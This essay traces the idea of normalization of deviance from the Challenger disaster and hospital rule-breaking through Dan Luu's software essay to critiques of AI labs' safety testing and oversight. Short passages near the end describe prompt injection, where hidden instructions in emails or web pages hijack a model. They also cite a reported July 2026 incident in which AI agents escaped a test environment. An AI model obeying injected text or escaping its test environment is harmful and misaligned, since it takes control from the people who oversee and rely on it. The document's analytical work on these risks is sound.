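# Dan Luu's essay on normalization of deviance in software companies, and its use in judging AI labs

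## From the Challenger disaster to a blog post about software

The engineer Dan Luu published the essay *Normalization of deviance* on a personal blog on December 29, 2015. Luu asks why well-regarded technology companies keep up, for years, practices that horrify outsiders. The title is a sociological term for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal, usually because nothing bad has followed yet. Luu argues that this happens in software companies for much the same reasons as in hospitals.

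Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, returned to Luu's essay in 2017, 2020, 2023 and about September 2025. In the most recent thread, preserved on the mirror site frontpage, one commenter argued that repeated layoffs discourage employees from raising the problems they see. Another admitted to having learned to ignore the proximity warnings in rented Teslas, until a passenger noticed how close the parked cars were. Critics of the companies that train the most capable AI models now use the same concept, mostly without mentioning Luu. The concept came from a study of the Challenger disaster and had changed considerably by the time Luu wrote about it.

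### Vaughan's account of Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the solid rocket boosters, had failed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had objected that the weather was too cold. They advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, had overruled the engineers.

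Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that the problem had begun years earlier. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Inspectors first found flight damage to them after the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. As more damage turned up, both organizations raised the amount they considered "acceptable". Most people concluded that managers had knowingly risked lives because of production pressure, the push to launch on time that makes safety steps look like obstacles. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette.

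The sociologist Diane Vaughan started out believing this too. Vaughan wanted a case of organizational misconduct for a book and thought NASA would be one. *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan's own account of the research, describes how that plan failed. In the thirteenth month of the research, Vaughan compared the three most controversial "rule violations" with NASA's written procedures and found that all three actions had complied with them.

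The Commission found that NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985, after a backup O-ring eroded in flight, and that the booster project manager then waived it before each remaining flight. Commission members were furious because they understood "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan discovered that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review but did not ground the shuttle. A waiver was the signed document that recorded the review and granted an exception. The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other components. NASA had decided before the first launch that some risks would always remain, and that engineers must judge before every flight whether to accept them.

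Vaughan then went through nearly a decade of booster decisions in order and found the same five steps repeated from launch to launch. Damage on a returned booster signaled potential danger, NASA officially acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the level of damage that engineers had just accepted became the baseline against which they judged the next deviation. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for wildland firefighters, Vaughan called the first acceptance the critical one. The engineers had expected no damage, found some, and judged it tolerable, and each later decision looked unremarkable by comparison.

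Small increases can add up to a large one when each review starts from the last accepted level. Suppose that an organization sets a limit of 100 units of damage, and that each review accepts 10% more than the one before. The first review allows 110 units and the second 121. The tenth allows 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259 units, although no reviewer approved an increase of more than 10%. If the reviewers had compared each request with the original limit, they would have seen that the tenth exceeded it by 159%, and somebody would probably have objected.

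The actual damage rose less evenly than this. The erosion found in November 1981 was 0.053 inches deep, and the Commission noted that it was the deepest ever found on a primary ring in that kind of joint. Over time, NASA became willing to fly with a wider range of damage. By the middle of 1985, the rings were eroding on every flight.

Vaughan attributes the lack of alarm to the order in which the information arrived. Some signals were mixed, because engineers found damage, fixed a cause, and then saw several clean flights. Others became routine, and once erosion was happening on every flight, the engineers took it as proof that they understood the joint. Vaughan also describes a weak signal from January 1985, when a shuttle that had stood through three nights at 19 to 20°F came back with bad O-ring damage. The engineers suspected the cold, but they had no data to prove it and did not expect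 such a cold spell again. Later writers use "weak signal" more broadly, for any sign of trouble that is easy to dismiss because it is ambiguous or common, or because it comes from someone without authority.

The organization's structure made matters worse. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top level, they had cut the material to two pages and ten minutes, leaving out the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators inspected only occasionally, and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that division of labor and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Everyone knew that the rings were eroding, but a sense of how serious this was didn't reach the people making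 the decisions.

Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct, and that conformity caused it. Her evidence is strong. She spent years studying more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews, while the Commission had three months. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan also found that the engineers who protested that night had signed off on the earlier flights.

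It is harder to settle whether Vaughan's account lets people off too lightly. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, read her draft and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." By Vaughan's account, the engineers tolerated erosion because they believed a second ring would hold if the first one failed. But the Commission found that in 1982 managers at the NASA center in charge of the boosters had accepted that the second ring stopped working as a backup once the motor reached 40% of its maximum expected pressure. That December they removed the word "redundant" from the joint's official rating. People can keep believing in a safeguard after its official rating has changed, but this looks less innocent than a standard that slipped without anyone noticing.

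### Banja's hospitals

John Banja, a medical ethicist at Emory University, brought the idea into medicine with *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010). He cites Vaughan repeatedly, but while NASA's engineers went wrong by following their procedures, Banja is concerned with doctors and nurses who skip well-established, easily recognized rules, often as a whole unit.

One of Banja's cases came from a physician who, as a medical student, had watched a long and difficult operation. The surgeon accidentally touched his plastic face mask with an instrument, so the instrument was no longer sterile. He froze for a few seconds while everyone stared, then carried on with it. Five minutes later he touched his mask with an instrument again. A nurse explained afterwards that it was no big deal, since they would load the patient with antibiotics. The patient recovered well. Newcomers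 learn from good outcomes like this that the rule was never very important. Banja draws on research on corporate corruption to explain how new staff see senior people break a rule, learn that joining in is rewarded, and then convince themselves that it is reasonable.

Banja gives seven reasons why this happens:

1. The rules seem stupid and inefficient.
2. Knowledge of the rules is imperfect and uneven.
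3. The work itself, along with new technology, disrupts habits of compliance.
4. Staff believe that they are breaking the rule for the patient's good.
5. Staff think that the rule is for other people, and that they can be trusted.
6. Workers are afraid to speak up.
7. Leaders withhold or dilute findings about problems.

The last of these resembles structural secrecy, but it includes deliberate concealment. Banja has in mind, among others, a supervisor who knows about the violations and keeps quiet so that the unit will not look bad. Vaughan had made a point of arguing that the Challenger disaster did not require concealment.

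Banja's evidence is mostly stories from clinicians and a lawsuit in which Banja was an expert witness. These show how a bad habit can develop but give little indication of how often it does. Banja also cites a 2005 study of more than 1,700 healthcare professionals, who found it "between difficult and impossible" to confront colleagues over problems such as rule-breaking and incompetence. *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010), an article on a website for clinicians, mentions a study in which about 17% of anesthesiologists disconnected blood pressure or heart monitoring cables before the patient had woken up.

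### Luu's essay and its readers

In a 2016 interview for the programming podcast Ruby Rogues, *249 RR The Normalization of Deviance with Dan Luu*, Luu described designing processors at a small startup and then working on specialized hardware at Google and Microsoft. Luu wrote the essay partly because of how Luu's own team at Microsoft did things, about which Luu was discreet, and partly because of friends' stories. The friends worked at companies whose platforms other businesses relied on, and they would mention in passing that their company had no automated tests, or no version control, the software that records every change to a program's code. This shocked Luu, but when Luu described something from Microsoft, the friends would ask whether it was a joke. Luu did not think Microsoft was any better than the other companies, and had got used to its practices.

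The essay doesn't mention Vaughan or Challenger. Luu thanks Sophie Smithburg and Marc Brooker for introducing the term, and works from Banja's paper, reusing six of its seven reasons. Luu quotes a passage from Banja about the "long incubation periods" of disasters, but leaves out the citation showing that those words are Vaughan's. So programmers received the hospital version of the idea, in which people know the rule and skip it. Someone who has read only Luu would not guess that the original case was about engineers who did what the procedures required. Luu also wrote of never having seen the term used about software, and many readers first saw it used that way in the essay. HackerNoon's *resetting norms in software development* credits the essay with introducing its writer to the term.

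Luu's essay, first titled "How Completely Messed Up Practices Become Normal", ranked second on the Hacker News front page of December 30, 2015, with 631 points and 252 comments, according to the archive *HN Time Capsule*. Within days, the security writer Bruce Schneier took up the concept in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, which appeared on a company blog and then, on January 11, 2016, on his own. Schneier started from a pilot's article about a plane crash. He reproduced Banja's seven reasons in full, wrote that the same factors turn up "again and again" in IT, and mentioned Luu in one sentence: "Dan Luu has written about this, too." A commenter, AlanS, objected that the pilot, Banja and Schneier were all describing flagrant violations, whereas the conduct Vaughan had studied became deviant only in hindsight.

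## How Luu explains bad practice becoming normal

### Growth first

Luu thinks a new company is right to focus on growth and leave security and reliability for later, because it is worth almost nothing and so has almost nothing to lose, apart from its users' data. But the people who work there learn to chase growth and ignore risk, and they keep doing so even when the company is worth more than a billion dollars and has plenty to lose. New hires from companies with better practices, such as Google or Amazon, are shocked. They often try to fix things, then leave when they can't.

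In the Ruby Rogues interview, Luu added that bad practices also persist because some teams have more power than others. The product team gets what it asks for because it has made the company valuable. Anyone there will say that tests and infrastructure matter, but when the infrastructure team warns that a new feature would make the system unstable, the company builds the feature anyway.

The results can be poor even by the company's own standards. Luu describes firms that sell platforms other businesses depend on, but whose platforms have only "two nines" of reliability, meaning they work 99% of the time. Such a platform is down for about 88 hours a year, and its customers' operations stop during those hours too.

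Luu introduces this history with "as far as I can tell" and infers it from a few employers and from friends' stories. It also stretches the concept of normalization of deviance, because a company that has never tested its software has not departed from any standard of its own. Luu is measuring it against what outsiders consider normal. Banja's reasons fit better where a company has a rule and its engineers skip it.

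### Six reasons, moved from hospitals to software

Some rules seem stupid to the people who have to follow them. Banja describes a neonatal unit where a second nurse had to enter a password to confirm that a colleague had thrown away leftover medication. The nurses were busy and resented the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords. Luu gives the example of a programmer at a cloud computing company who wanted to release a new configuration, the settings that control how software runs. It failed its tests, and the programmer overrode the rule against releasing it. It then failed on the "canary", the small group of machines that gets a change first, and the programmer overrode the next rule as well, certain that the fault lay elsewhere. The configuration was correct, but it triggered a hidden bug in the underlying software, and Luu thinks only luck kept the damage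 small.

Luu argues from cases like this that companies make rigid rules about releases because people are bad at predicting how one failure will lead to another. The same weakness prevents an engineer who is about to release something from seeing what the rule is for.

Luu puts the November 2014 outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in the same category, and his account can be compared with Microsoft's public postmortem, *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas*. According to the postmortem, engineers had written a change to speed up Table storage, one kind of Azure storage, and had run it successfully on part of the live system for several weeks. Policy required a staged deploy, in which a few machines get the change first and the rest get it only if nothing breaks. But the engineer responsible thought the weeks of testing had made the change low risk, and enabled it everywhere.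 The change was also mistakenly applied to Blob storage, a different kind, where it sent servers into an infinite loop. Microsoft reversed the change within 30 minutes, but the looping servers could not accept the correction, so engineers had to restart them. The main disruption lasted about five hours.

This supports Luu's account of why the engineer skipped the step. It also illustrates why staged deploys are useful, since the engineer's confidence came from weeks of data about Table storage and the failure happened in Blob storage. But the incident would be an example of normalization of deviance only if engineers on that team skipped staging regularly, and Microsoft's postmortem does not cover whether they did.

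Employees also differ in how well they know the rules, and newcomers can learn the bad practice as if it were the rule. Luu borrows an example from the programmer Julia Evans, in which a new employee is horrified by something and longtime employees reply that they know about it and are concerned. The new employee gets used to it, and gives the same reply when the next newcomer is equally horrified.

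People then carry these beliefs from job to job. Luu once worked on an open-source project whose build, the process that turns source code into a working program, was regularly broken. Colleagues said the project was doing better than average. Luu checked the data, found that it was close to the worst of its kind, and wrote that keeping a build working nearly all the time takes fairly little effort. The most common response was that Luu must work with superstar programmers. At another company, where the build broke several times a day, somebody told Luu not to worry because it slowed everyone down equally. The company ranked its engineers against one another, so a problem that everybody shared didn't lower anyone's rank.

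Hospital research offers some independent support for Evans's account of the newcomer. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study, describes a clinician who joined a hospital and found its process for requesting transfusion blood oddly loose. The clinician said that once you have been there for a while, you accept that this is how things work. This is an anecdote that a staff member relayed second-hand, but the researchers heard enough similar accounts to describe the acceptance of poor standards in Vaughan's terms.

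Sometimes people break a rule out of kindness. Banja's example is a worker who drew blood from newborns and tore the fingertip off one glove, against infection rules, to feel for the vein and spare the baby extra needles. The second-worst outage Luu can think of began similarly. An engineer noticed a database service slowing down and had a fix. To spare customers the slowdown, the engineer sent the fix to every machine at once instead of deploying it in stages. The fix exposed a bug that took the service down worldwide. In both cases somebody was already suffering, and the accident the rule guarded against was unlikely.

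Other people think a rule is meant for somebody less trustworthy. Growing companies eventually have to stop giving every employee access to everything, and some employees take this as an insult. Luu writes that for a long time Facebook let all its staff look at anyone's profile, and cites comments on Hacker News that some recruiters advertised this as a perk. Startups that list "trust" and "transparency" among their values find it especially hard to argue for restrictions. But restrictions are useful even for an employee who isn't tempted to snoop, because an intruder who steals that employee's password gets the same access.

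Banja illustrates the fear of speaking up with a doctor with terrible handwriting who snapped at nurses when they asked what he had written, so they guessed. Luu thinks friendly workplaces may be just as bad, because people there are afraid of seeming mean. In the interview, Luu reported almost never having received negative feedback, despite making plenty of mistakes.

Finally, bad news gets softened as it moves up the hierarchy. Within about a year of leaving school, Luu suggested a better way of doing something to the senior person in his group. His colleague agreed that it would make failure less likely and no more harmful, but said that a failure would be really embarrassing if they had done it Luu's way, and that avoiding embarrassment mattered more. Luu told Ruby Rogues a more extreme story about a friend who had reached one of the top engineering ranks at a large company. Executives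 wanted to merge the friend's small project into a grander one, which the friend was sure would fail. So the friend kept lying to them, promising to finish within a week when the work needed another six months. The grand project collapsed and the small one succeeded. Luu finds this depressing and hears similar stories fairly often. The friend's behavior goes well beyond structural secrecy, which requires no lying, and the story is an awkward cautionary tale because the friend was right about the grand project.

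The essay leaves out Banja's third reason, that the work itself, along with new technology, disrupts people's habits of following rules. Banja says new equipment forces staff to improvise, and mentions the computer passwords still taped to monitors in hospital units. Banja also quotes Richard Cook, author of a short treatise on how complex systems fail, who warned that technology introduced to eliminate familiar failures often creates rarer but much larger ones. The omission is strange for an essay about an industry that changes its tools so often, and Luu doesn't explain it. Schneier kept the reason in. Without it, the list is little help to a team whose old rules no longer fit its tools and who has no new ones.

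Most of Luu's cases are anonymous, so nobody outside can check them. They come from three employers and a circle of friends, and friends tend to pass on the stories that shocked them. Luu has relied on inaccurate insider information before. Luu (2021) lists serious errors on the blog, including a 2016 article that used figures from someone who worked on a search engine. When Luu measured the real figures, the insider's were wrong by several orders of magnitude. The list does not include the essay on normalization of deviance.

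The anecdotes are good evidence that such practices exist at well-regarded companies and that capable people defend them. They don't show how common the practices are or how much harm they do. Companies write postmortems when something breaks, so an engineer who had skipped staging 200 times without trouble would not appear in any of them. Without knowing about those 200 times, we can't say how dangerous the shortcut was.

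### The test that needs to pass only once

One of Luu's examples is flaky, a Python library that lets programmers add the marker "@flaky" to automated tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Luu asked current and former co-workers from three companies what the marker did, and they all guessed that it ran the test several times and reported a failure if any run failed. Luu writes that in practice, people use it to report a pass if any run passes. Luu also claims that the vast majority of the San Francisco Bay Area's billion-dollar startups that used Python used this library.

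Luu is right about the library. The documentation from Box, its creator, describes two settings, the maximum number of runs and the minimum number of passes. In the copy of the source code published by Debian, a version of Linux, the defaults are two runs and one pass. To get the behavior that Luu's co-workers expected, a programmer has to set the library to require two passes out of two.

Suppose a real bug makes a test fail half the time, and each run is independent. A single run would catch the bug 50% of the time. With the default settings, the library reports a failure only if both runs fail, so it catches the bug 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the time. Under the rule the co-workers imagined, the test passes only if both runs pass, which also has a 25% chance, so the library would report the bug 75% of the time. These engineers thought their tests were three times as likely to catch such a bug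 as they really were. The ratio is larger for a rarer bug. If the test fails one time in ten, the default catches the bug 1% of the time, and the imagined rule would catch it 19% of the time.

Sensible people choose the lenient setting because false alarms are so disruptive. Imagine 100 tests, each of which fails 1% of the time for a reason unrelated to the product, such as a slow network. Without retries, all 100 will pass together only about 37% of the time, so nearly two in three builds will fail even when the product is fine. With one retry per test, about 99% of builds will pass. Box recommends the library as an alternative to deleting or skipping unreliable tests, and by default it prints a report on the flaky ones at the end, so an engineer who reads it can still find the bug.

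*230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes retrying failed tests as now ordinary practice. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examines what retries might hide, using the results of 10,000 consecutive builds, about nine months' worth, from Chromium, a large open-source browser project that Google helps maintain. Chromium's testing system reruns a failed test up to five times, and if any rerun succeeds, it labels the test flaky and does not block the build. A bug that makes a test fail half the time would therefore block a build only if the test failed six times in a row, which has a one in 64 chance of happening.

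More than a third of the faults that Chromium's tests caught came from tests that were flaky at some other time. A team that routinely ignores its flaky tests would therefore miss many real bugs. If anything, this figure is too low, because the researchers counted a failure as a real fault only when every rerun failed too. They attributed intermittent bugs, like those in the calculation above, to flakiness. In one example, a printing test timed out and then passed on the second try. Chromium's developers traced the problem to a huge memory request that sometimes crashed the process handling graphics. Whether one blames the test for requesting too much memory or the browser for crashing, the failure reflected a real problem.

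Teams can reduce test flakiness instead of accepting it. Haben and colleagues mention a system at Apple that scored and ranked flaky tests so that engineers could monitor them. It helped cut flakiness by 44%, while the tests lost less than 1% of their ability to detect faults.

Luu has done this too. In the interview, Luu described regularly running a script at work that produced 71 warnings. Luu would glance at them, treating 71 as the baseline, and investigate only if the number rose to 72. Luu said it was impossible to check every warning because there would not be enough hours in the day to run even four such scripts.

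### What Luu would do about it

Luu trusts enforcement more than reminders. Signs telling doctors and nurses to wash their hands save lives, Luu argues, but having people stand at the washing stations and make everyone wash saves more. The equivalent in software is code review, in which a colleague has to approve a change before it is added to the codebase.

Later medical research gives this partial support. Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, put carefully designed signs by the hand sanitizer in 58 units of nine American veterans' hospitals. Staff cleaned their hands 48.9% of the time when entering a patient's room before the signs went up and 50.1% afterwards, which was not a significant change. In the units that swapped their signs every week, hand cleaning got worse. The researchers did not remove or standardize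 the hospitals' existing signs, so the study did not cleanly compare signs with no signs.

Watching people seems to work better. In *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)*, British hospitals had someone observe a nurse or healthcare assistant for 20 minutes, give feedback on the spot, and help plan how to fix any lapses. Intensive care units that returned one observation form in a month bought an estimated 22% more soap than before the trial, and those that returned four or more bought 71% more. The keenest units may have been improving anyway, and soap purchases are only an indirect measure of handwashing.

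*Impact of Direct Observation on Hand Hygiene Compliance* reports that staff at a dental university hospital cleaned their hands 15.6% of the times they should have when observers watched secretly, and still only 36.0% when observers watched openly after a training course. The training may account for some of the rise.

Luu has in mind making the shortcut impossible, which is stronger than watching for it. Microsoft did something closer to that after the Azure outage. It had relied on engineers to follow the staged deploy policy, and it changed its release tools to enforce the policy.

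Enforcement does little to change what gets people promoted. Luu has heard that most companies promote people for shipping features and handling emergencies, not for the maintenance that prevents them. A small company can fix this easily. Luu once worked at one with about 100 people, where the chief executive knew what everyone was doing and could reward good work almost immediately.

Luu compares two large companies that tried to change bad practice. At company A, someone senior ordered better rewards for dull but critical work, then reviewed survey data, spot-checked decisions and gave feedback. Luu's "subjective perception" is that maintenance never became quite as well rewarded as shiny new projects, but people could do it without seriously damaging their careers. At company B, engineers and many managers agreed that there was a problem. Executives responded with pronouncements and, for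 really important matters, a video followed by a compulsory multiple-choice quiz. The engineers concluded that management was out of touch, but management never heard this. The two companies may also have differed in many ways besides how they followed up on an order.

Banja's first recommendation is to pay attention to weak signals, and Luu considers how that works when the signal comes from a new employee who is horrified by what they see. People listen when a vice president thinks something is broken, but a new employee doesn't know whom to tell, and is used to the problem by the time they find out. Weak signals are also everywhere, and Luu admits he has no general method for picking out the ones that matter. On Ruby Rogues, the panelist Coraline Ada Ehmke suggested making deliberate use of new hires' first weeks. Luu was already keeping a list of the practices that made a new colleague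 grimace, but the team was too busy to fix them.

Luu thinks that companies could notice more if they cared to. Company B studied hundreds of competing products in minute detail, and its staff got upset if a rival had even one screen that was simpler. Meanwhile, a third of the new hires in Luu's part of the company lacked an account, an office or a computer, sometimes for weeks or months.

In Luu's experience, companies usually change because of embarrassment. Google, which Luu considered the best in the world at security, had supposedly once tried to protect its monitoring pages by adding a "z" to their addresses so outsiders wouldn't guess them. Luu's essay credits this story to people who were there, but in the interview a few months later Luu was "not 100% sure it's true". Google improved after a few embarrassments gave some leverage to the people who wanted to do things properly. Microsoft,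 in Luu's telling, was ridiculed in the security world until it suffered several disastrous attacks. Even with orders from the top, the change was brutal, because opponents argued that the company had got to where it was in 2003 without wasting time on security.

Companies that improved quietly would not produce stories like these, so Luu may be overestimating how much embarrassment matters. Embarrassment is clearly not enough by itself, since the essay also mentions well-regarded startups where everyone could still see almost everything after a first or even second bad security breach.

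Luu admits to having no solution. The essay does not cover how to persuade someone to change the incentives, because the topic is too long and messy. In the interview, Luu called Banja's recommendations sensible but "incredibly hard to do", partly because companies reward the opposite. For example, Banja advises against unreasonable optimism, but nobody gets promoted for listing the 14 ways their project went wrong. Luu had seen companies that had overcome these problems, but had never been at one while it was changing and did not know how to bring the change about. One possibility, which Luu took from the programmer Yossi Kreinin, was an employee unreasonable enough to keep doing the right thing against their manager's wishes. Luu had seen this work occasionally, but it usually went badly for the employee.

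## Who applies the idea to AI labs, and whether they cite Luu

Web searches turn up no article, paper or blog post about AI labs that links to Luu's essay. Such searches easily miss forum comments and lab employees' personal blogs, so someone may have cited it. But the writers who have most directly applied normalization of deviance to AI credit Vaughan.

There are a few weak signs that the essay has reached people interested in AI. Pablo Stafforini, a writer in the effective altruism movement, which takes a close interest in AI risk, lists it in an online bibliography, with an AI-generated summary that doesn't mention AI labs. Someone who had learned the concept from software engineering, perhaps from Luu or one of Luu's readers, introduced it in a forum post, but the post is about personal habits and community norms. In the Hacker News thread on frontpage, the commenter who thought that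 layoffs discourage people from raising problems suggested that AI teams at Microsoft and Google might be an exception, because they are cut off from the rest of the company.

### Luu on priorities

A different piece of Luu's writing did come up in a discussion of AI labs, in the comments on *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023). A member of the team that runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, published the post there. It is about a plan, similar to OpenAI's at the time, in which a lab builds a weak AI, uses it to work out how to control a stronger one, and repeats this with increasingly powerful systems, stopping if the next one would be too dangerous. The writer thought that people had argued a lot about whether the technical steps would work, and too little about whether a company could stop.

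Employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the safety procedures, some of which are only for show. A pause leaves researchers idle and worried about their jobs, and they can leave to do the same work for a competitor. People at the labs seemed to treat these problems as one of their top seven priorities, and the writer thought they needed to be in the top three. Culture also changes slowly. An Iowa hospital group reported reducing its serious accidents over eight years (the writer wasn't sure what its graph measured), and some people expected AI to match human abilities in less time than that.

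A commenter called rpglover64 thought the situation was worse, because an organization can have only one top priority. If a lab's top priority is anything other than this kind of carefulness, it will override carefulness too often, and if it is carefulness, the lab probably never gets started. The commenter linked to a Twitter thread by Luu, which someone then reposted on LessWrong as *dan luu on you can only communicate one top priority*.

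When Luu joined Azure, colleagues said that the biggest risk to the business was more global outages, which could drive away major customers for good. Yet the vice presidents talked only about moving fast. Luu asked why, and learned that if they called for both speed and reliability, people would use each as an excuse for failing at the other. Luu found this odd at first but came to agree. Luu has since watched quite a few senior managers try mixed messages, and has never seen it work in a major organization at a large company, though it did work at a startup. Microsoft later changed the message from speed to reliability. When Luu checked a third party's measurements, Azure was more reliable than Google's cloud and close to Amazon's.

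If Luu is right, a lab that tells thousands of employees to be both first and safe will confuse them, and each team will pick the goal it prefers. Azure put speed first and reliability second, which worked because Microsoft survived the outages in between. The same approach would be dangerous for a lab, because the accidents discussed in the LessWrong post are ones that nobody would survive.

Readers of the thread reasonably objected that large organizations can put the nuance into policies and rules and use a single value only to guide everyday decisions. Azure is an example, since its release tools now enforce staged deploys whatever the vice presidents emphasize. Another reader saw no reason a company couldn't have a second, clearly lower priority. A third applied Luu's argument to the AI safety movement, saying it should simply have told people not to work for companies that make AI more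 capable. The movement's more nuanced advice had arguably ended up helping Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Tedious safety tests

In December 2024, OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model with a report on its safety testing, and critics noticed that the company had tested a different version from the one it released. An OpenAI engineer said on Twitter that progress was so fast that staff had to write more of these reports, and that the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their abilities.

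One forum user took this to mean that the tests were annoying to run and a rough approximation had seemed good enough. Because no law required the tests, the user expected researchers who disliked running them to cut corners, and doubted that shaming people would help. The user argued that safety researchers should instead design tests so easy to run that even a colleague who thinks they are pointless has no reason to skip them.

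This matches Luu's point about rules that seem stupid, but the post does not mention Luu. Its evidence is weak, because the engineer talked about the pace of work and the purpose of the tests, and the mention of tedium came from what the critic called a "loose translation". Testing an earlier version can also be reasonable if little has changed since, but somebody has to check that little has changed.

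The proposed remedy is risky because the easiest way to make a test painless is to make it easy to pass, as programmers did when they reran flaky tests until they succeeded. A Hacker News commenter on frontpage suggested instead that organizations regularly review their alarms and procedures and remove the useless ones, so that people respect the rest. This may matter for AI labs too. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* reports that people in biology described biosafety rules as somewhat too strict and said that lab workers assume the rules exist to protect the institution from blame.

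### Rehberger and Willison on trusting AI output

In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recommended *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in a piece of the same name (Willison, 2025). Both were concerned with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Willison had worried for some time that nobody would take the problem seriously until an attack caused real economic harm and made headlines.

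Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable when it isn't. Models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, but companies still let them take actions with serious consequences. This usually goes well, so companies become less careful, and some stop having a human check the model's work because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

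A company can learn something from a clean record. Suppose an AI model handles 1,000 emails without causing harm, and every email has the same small, independent chance of leading to disaster. The company can then be 95% confident that the chance is below about 0.3%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of 1,000 clean results in a row. But if its customers send the model a million emails, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 disasters. The calculation also assumes that future emails will resemble past ones. That assumption fails once an attacker finds a trick that works, and the 1,000 clean results are then very little help in predicting what happens next.

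Willison credits the concept to Vaughan, but he describes it as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards, which is closer to Banja's version. People now attribute that popular version to Vaughan, so it's hard to tell whether Luu influenced a text like this.

Rehberger's argument is about AI products and the companies that sell or use them, including many besides the labs. It is most convincing where a company stopped requiring human approval of a model's actions without new evidence that the model was safe. But a company might also drop the requirement because the model had improved, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

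### Barkett and colleagues on the labs

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the concept to how labs are run. As far as they know, theirs is the first sustained attempt to do so, although other writers on AI risk had already used Challenger as a warning. Their 65 references include three works by Vaughan and none by Luu or Banja. The reference closest to Luu's subject is an article on what software organizations can learn from the Boeing 737 MAX.

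They adopt Vaughan's version of the idea, so they think a lab could complete all its safety processes and still drift toward disaster. They identify four mechanisms and illustrate them with Challenger and two other cases.

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had got used to handling small faults with improvised workarounds, often without reporting them. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open. The instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, so the operators misunderstood the reactor's condition and acted on that misunderstanding, and the reactor partially melted down. Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus, modified its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. It added software called MCAS that could push the nose down, at first only in rare situations. Boeing then expanded what the software could do and made it rely on a single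 sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator, the FAA, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Two of the planes crashed within five months.

Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often those mechanisms end in failure. Neither their cases nor Luu's postmortems include organizations that drifted in the same way but never had an accident.

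The first mechanism is production pressure. Labs compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so an evaluation that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues claim that people arguing for caution at the labs now have to prove their case, as the engineers did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, years before ChatGPT, and include a book on superintelligence and a theoretical model of an AI race. These three give reasons to expect such a shift, but they can't be evidence that it has happened at today's labs.

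The second is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the lab takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are good, and shifts its baseline for the next model. Barkett and colleagues call it "logically invalid" to infer safety from the absence of disaster. That is too strong, because a clean record is some evidence, as with the 1,000 emails. But the record covers only the old model, and a more capable one may fail in ways that the old one couldn't. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, to show that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

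Their evidence for structural secrecy is that safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information, and that several safety researchers have left labs complaining that products came first. The departures don't support this explanation well. One of these researchers, Jan Leike, was an executive at OpenAI and its head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. When he left in May 2024, he said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. The other executives had presumably heard his concerns. If they understood them and went ahead anyway, the problem was their priorities, and the way information moved through the company explains little.

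Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. Labs write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's planes. The expertise needed to check a lab's work comes mainly from building the models, so outsiders fall further behind each year. This is the paper's best-supported comparison, because anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them. But "erosion" is the wrong word, because AI labs never had a strong regulator to lose. The startups Luu describes had never had good security practices either. Barkett and colleagues partly answer this objection by observing that, in a field with no mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline.

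Their remedies try to change who has the power to stop a release:

- A lab's safety staff should report to people who are not responsible for meeting release dates, and should be able to delay a release without those people overruling them.
- Before a release, the lab should write down how its decisions could lead to a disaster.
- Anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written answer, and the objection should go up a separate chain of command.
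- Outside evaluators should have access that does not depend on the lab's cooperation, get their funding elsewhere, and publish what they find.
- Staff should be able to report incidents anonymously and without punishment, as in aviation.
- Labs should treat interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, as a requirement for safety and fund it accordingly.

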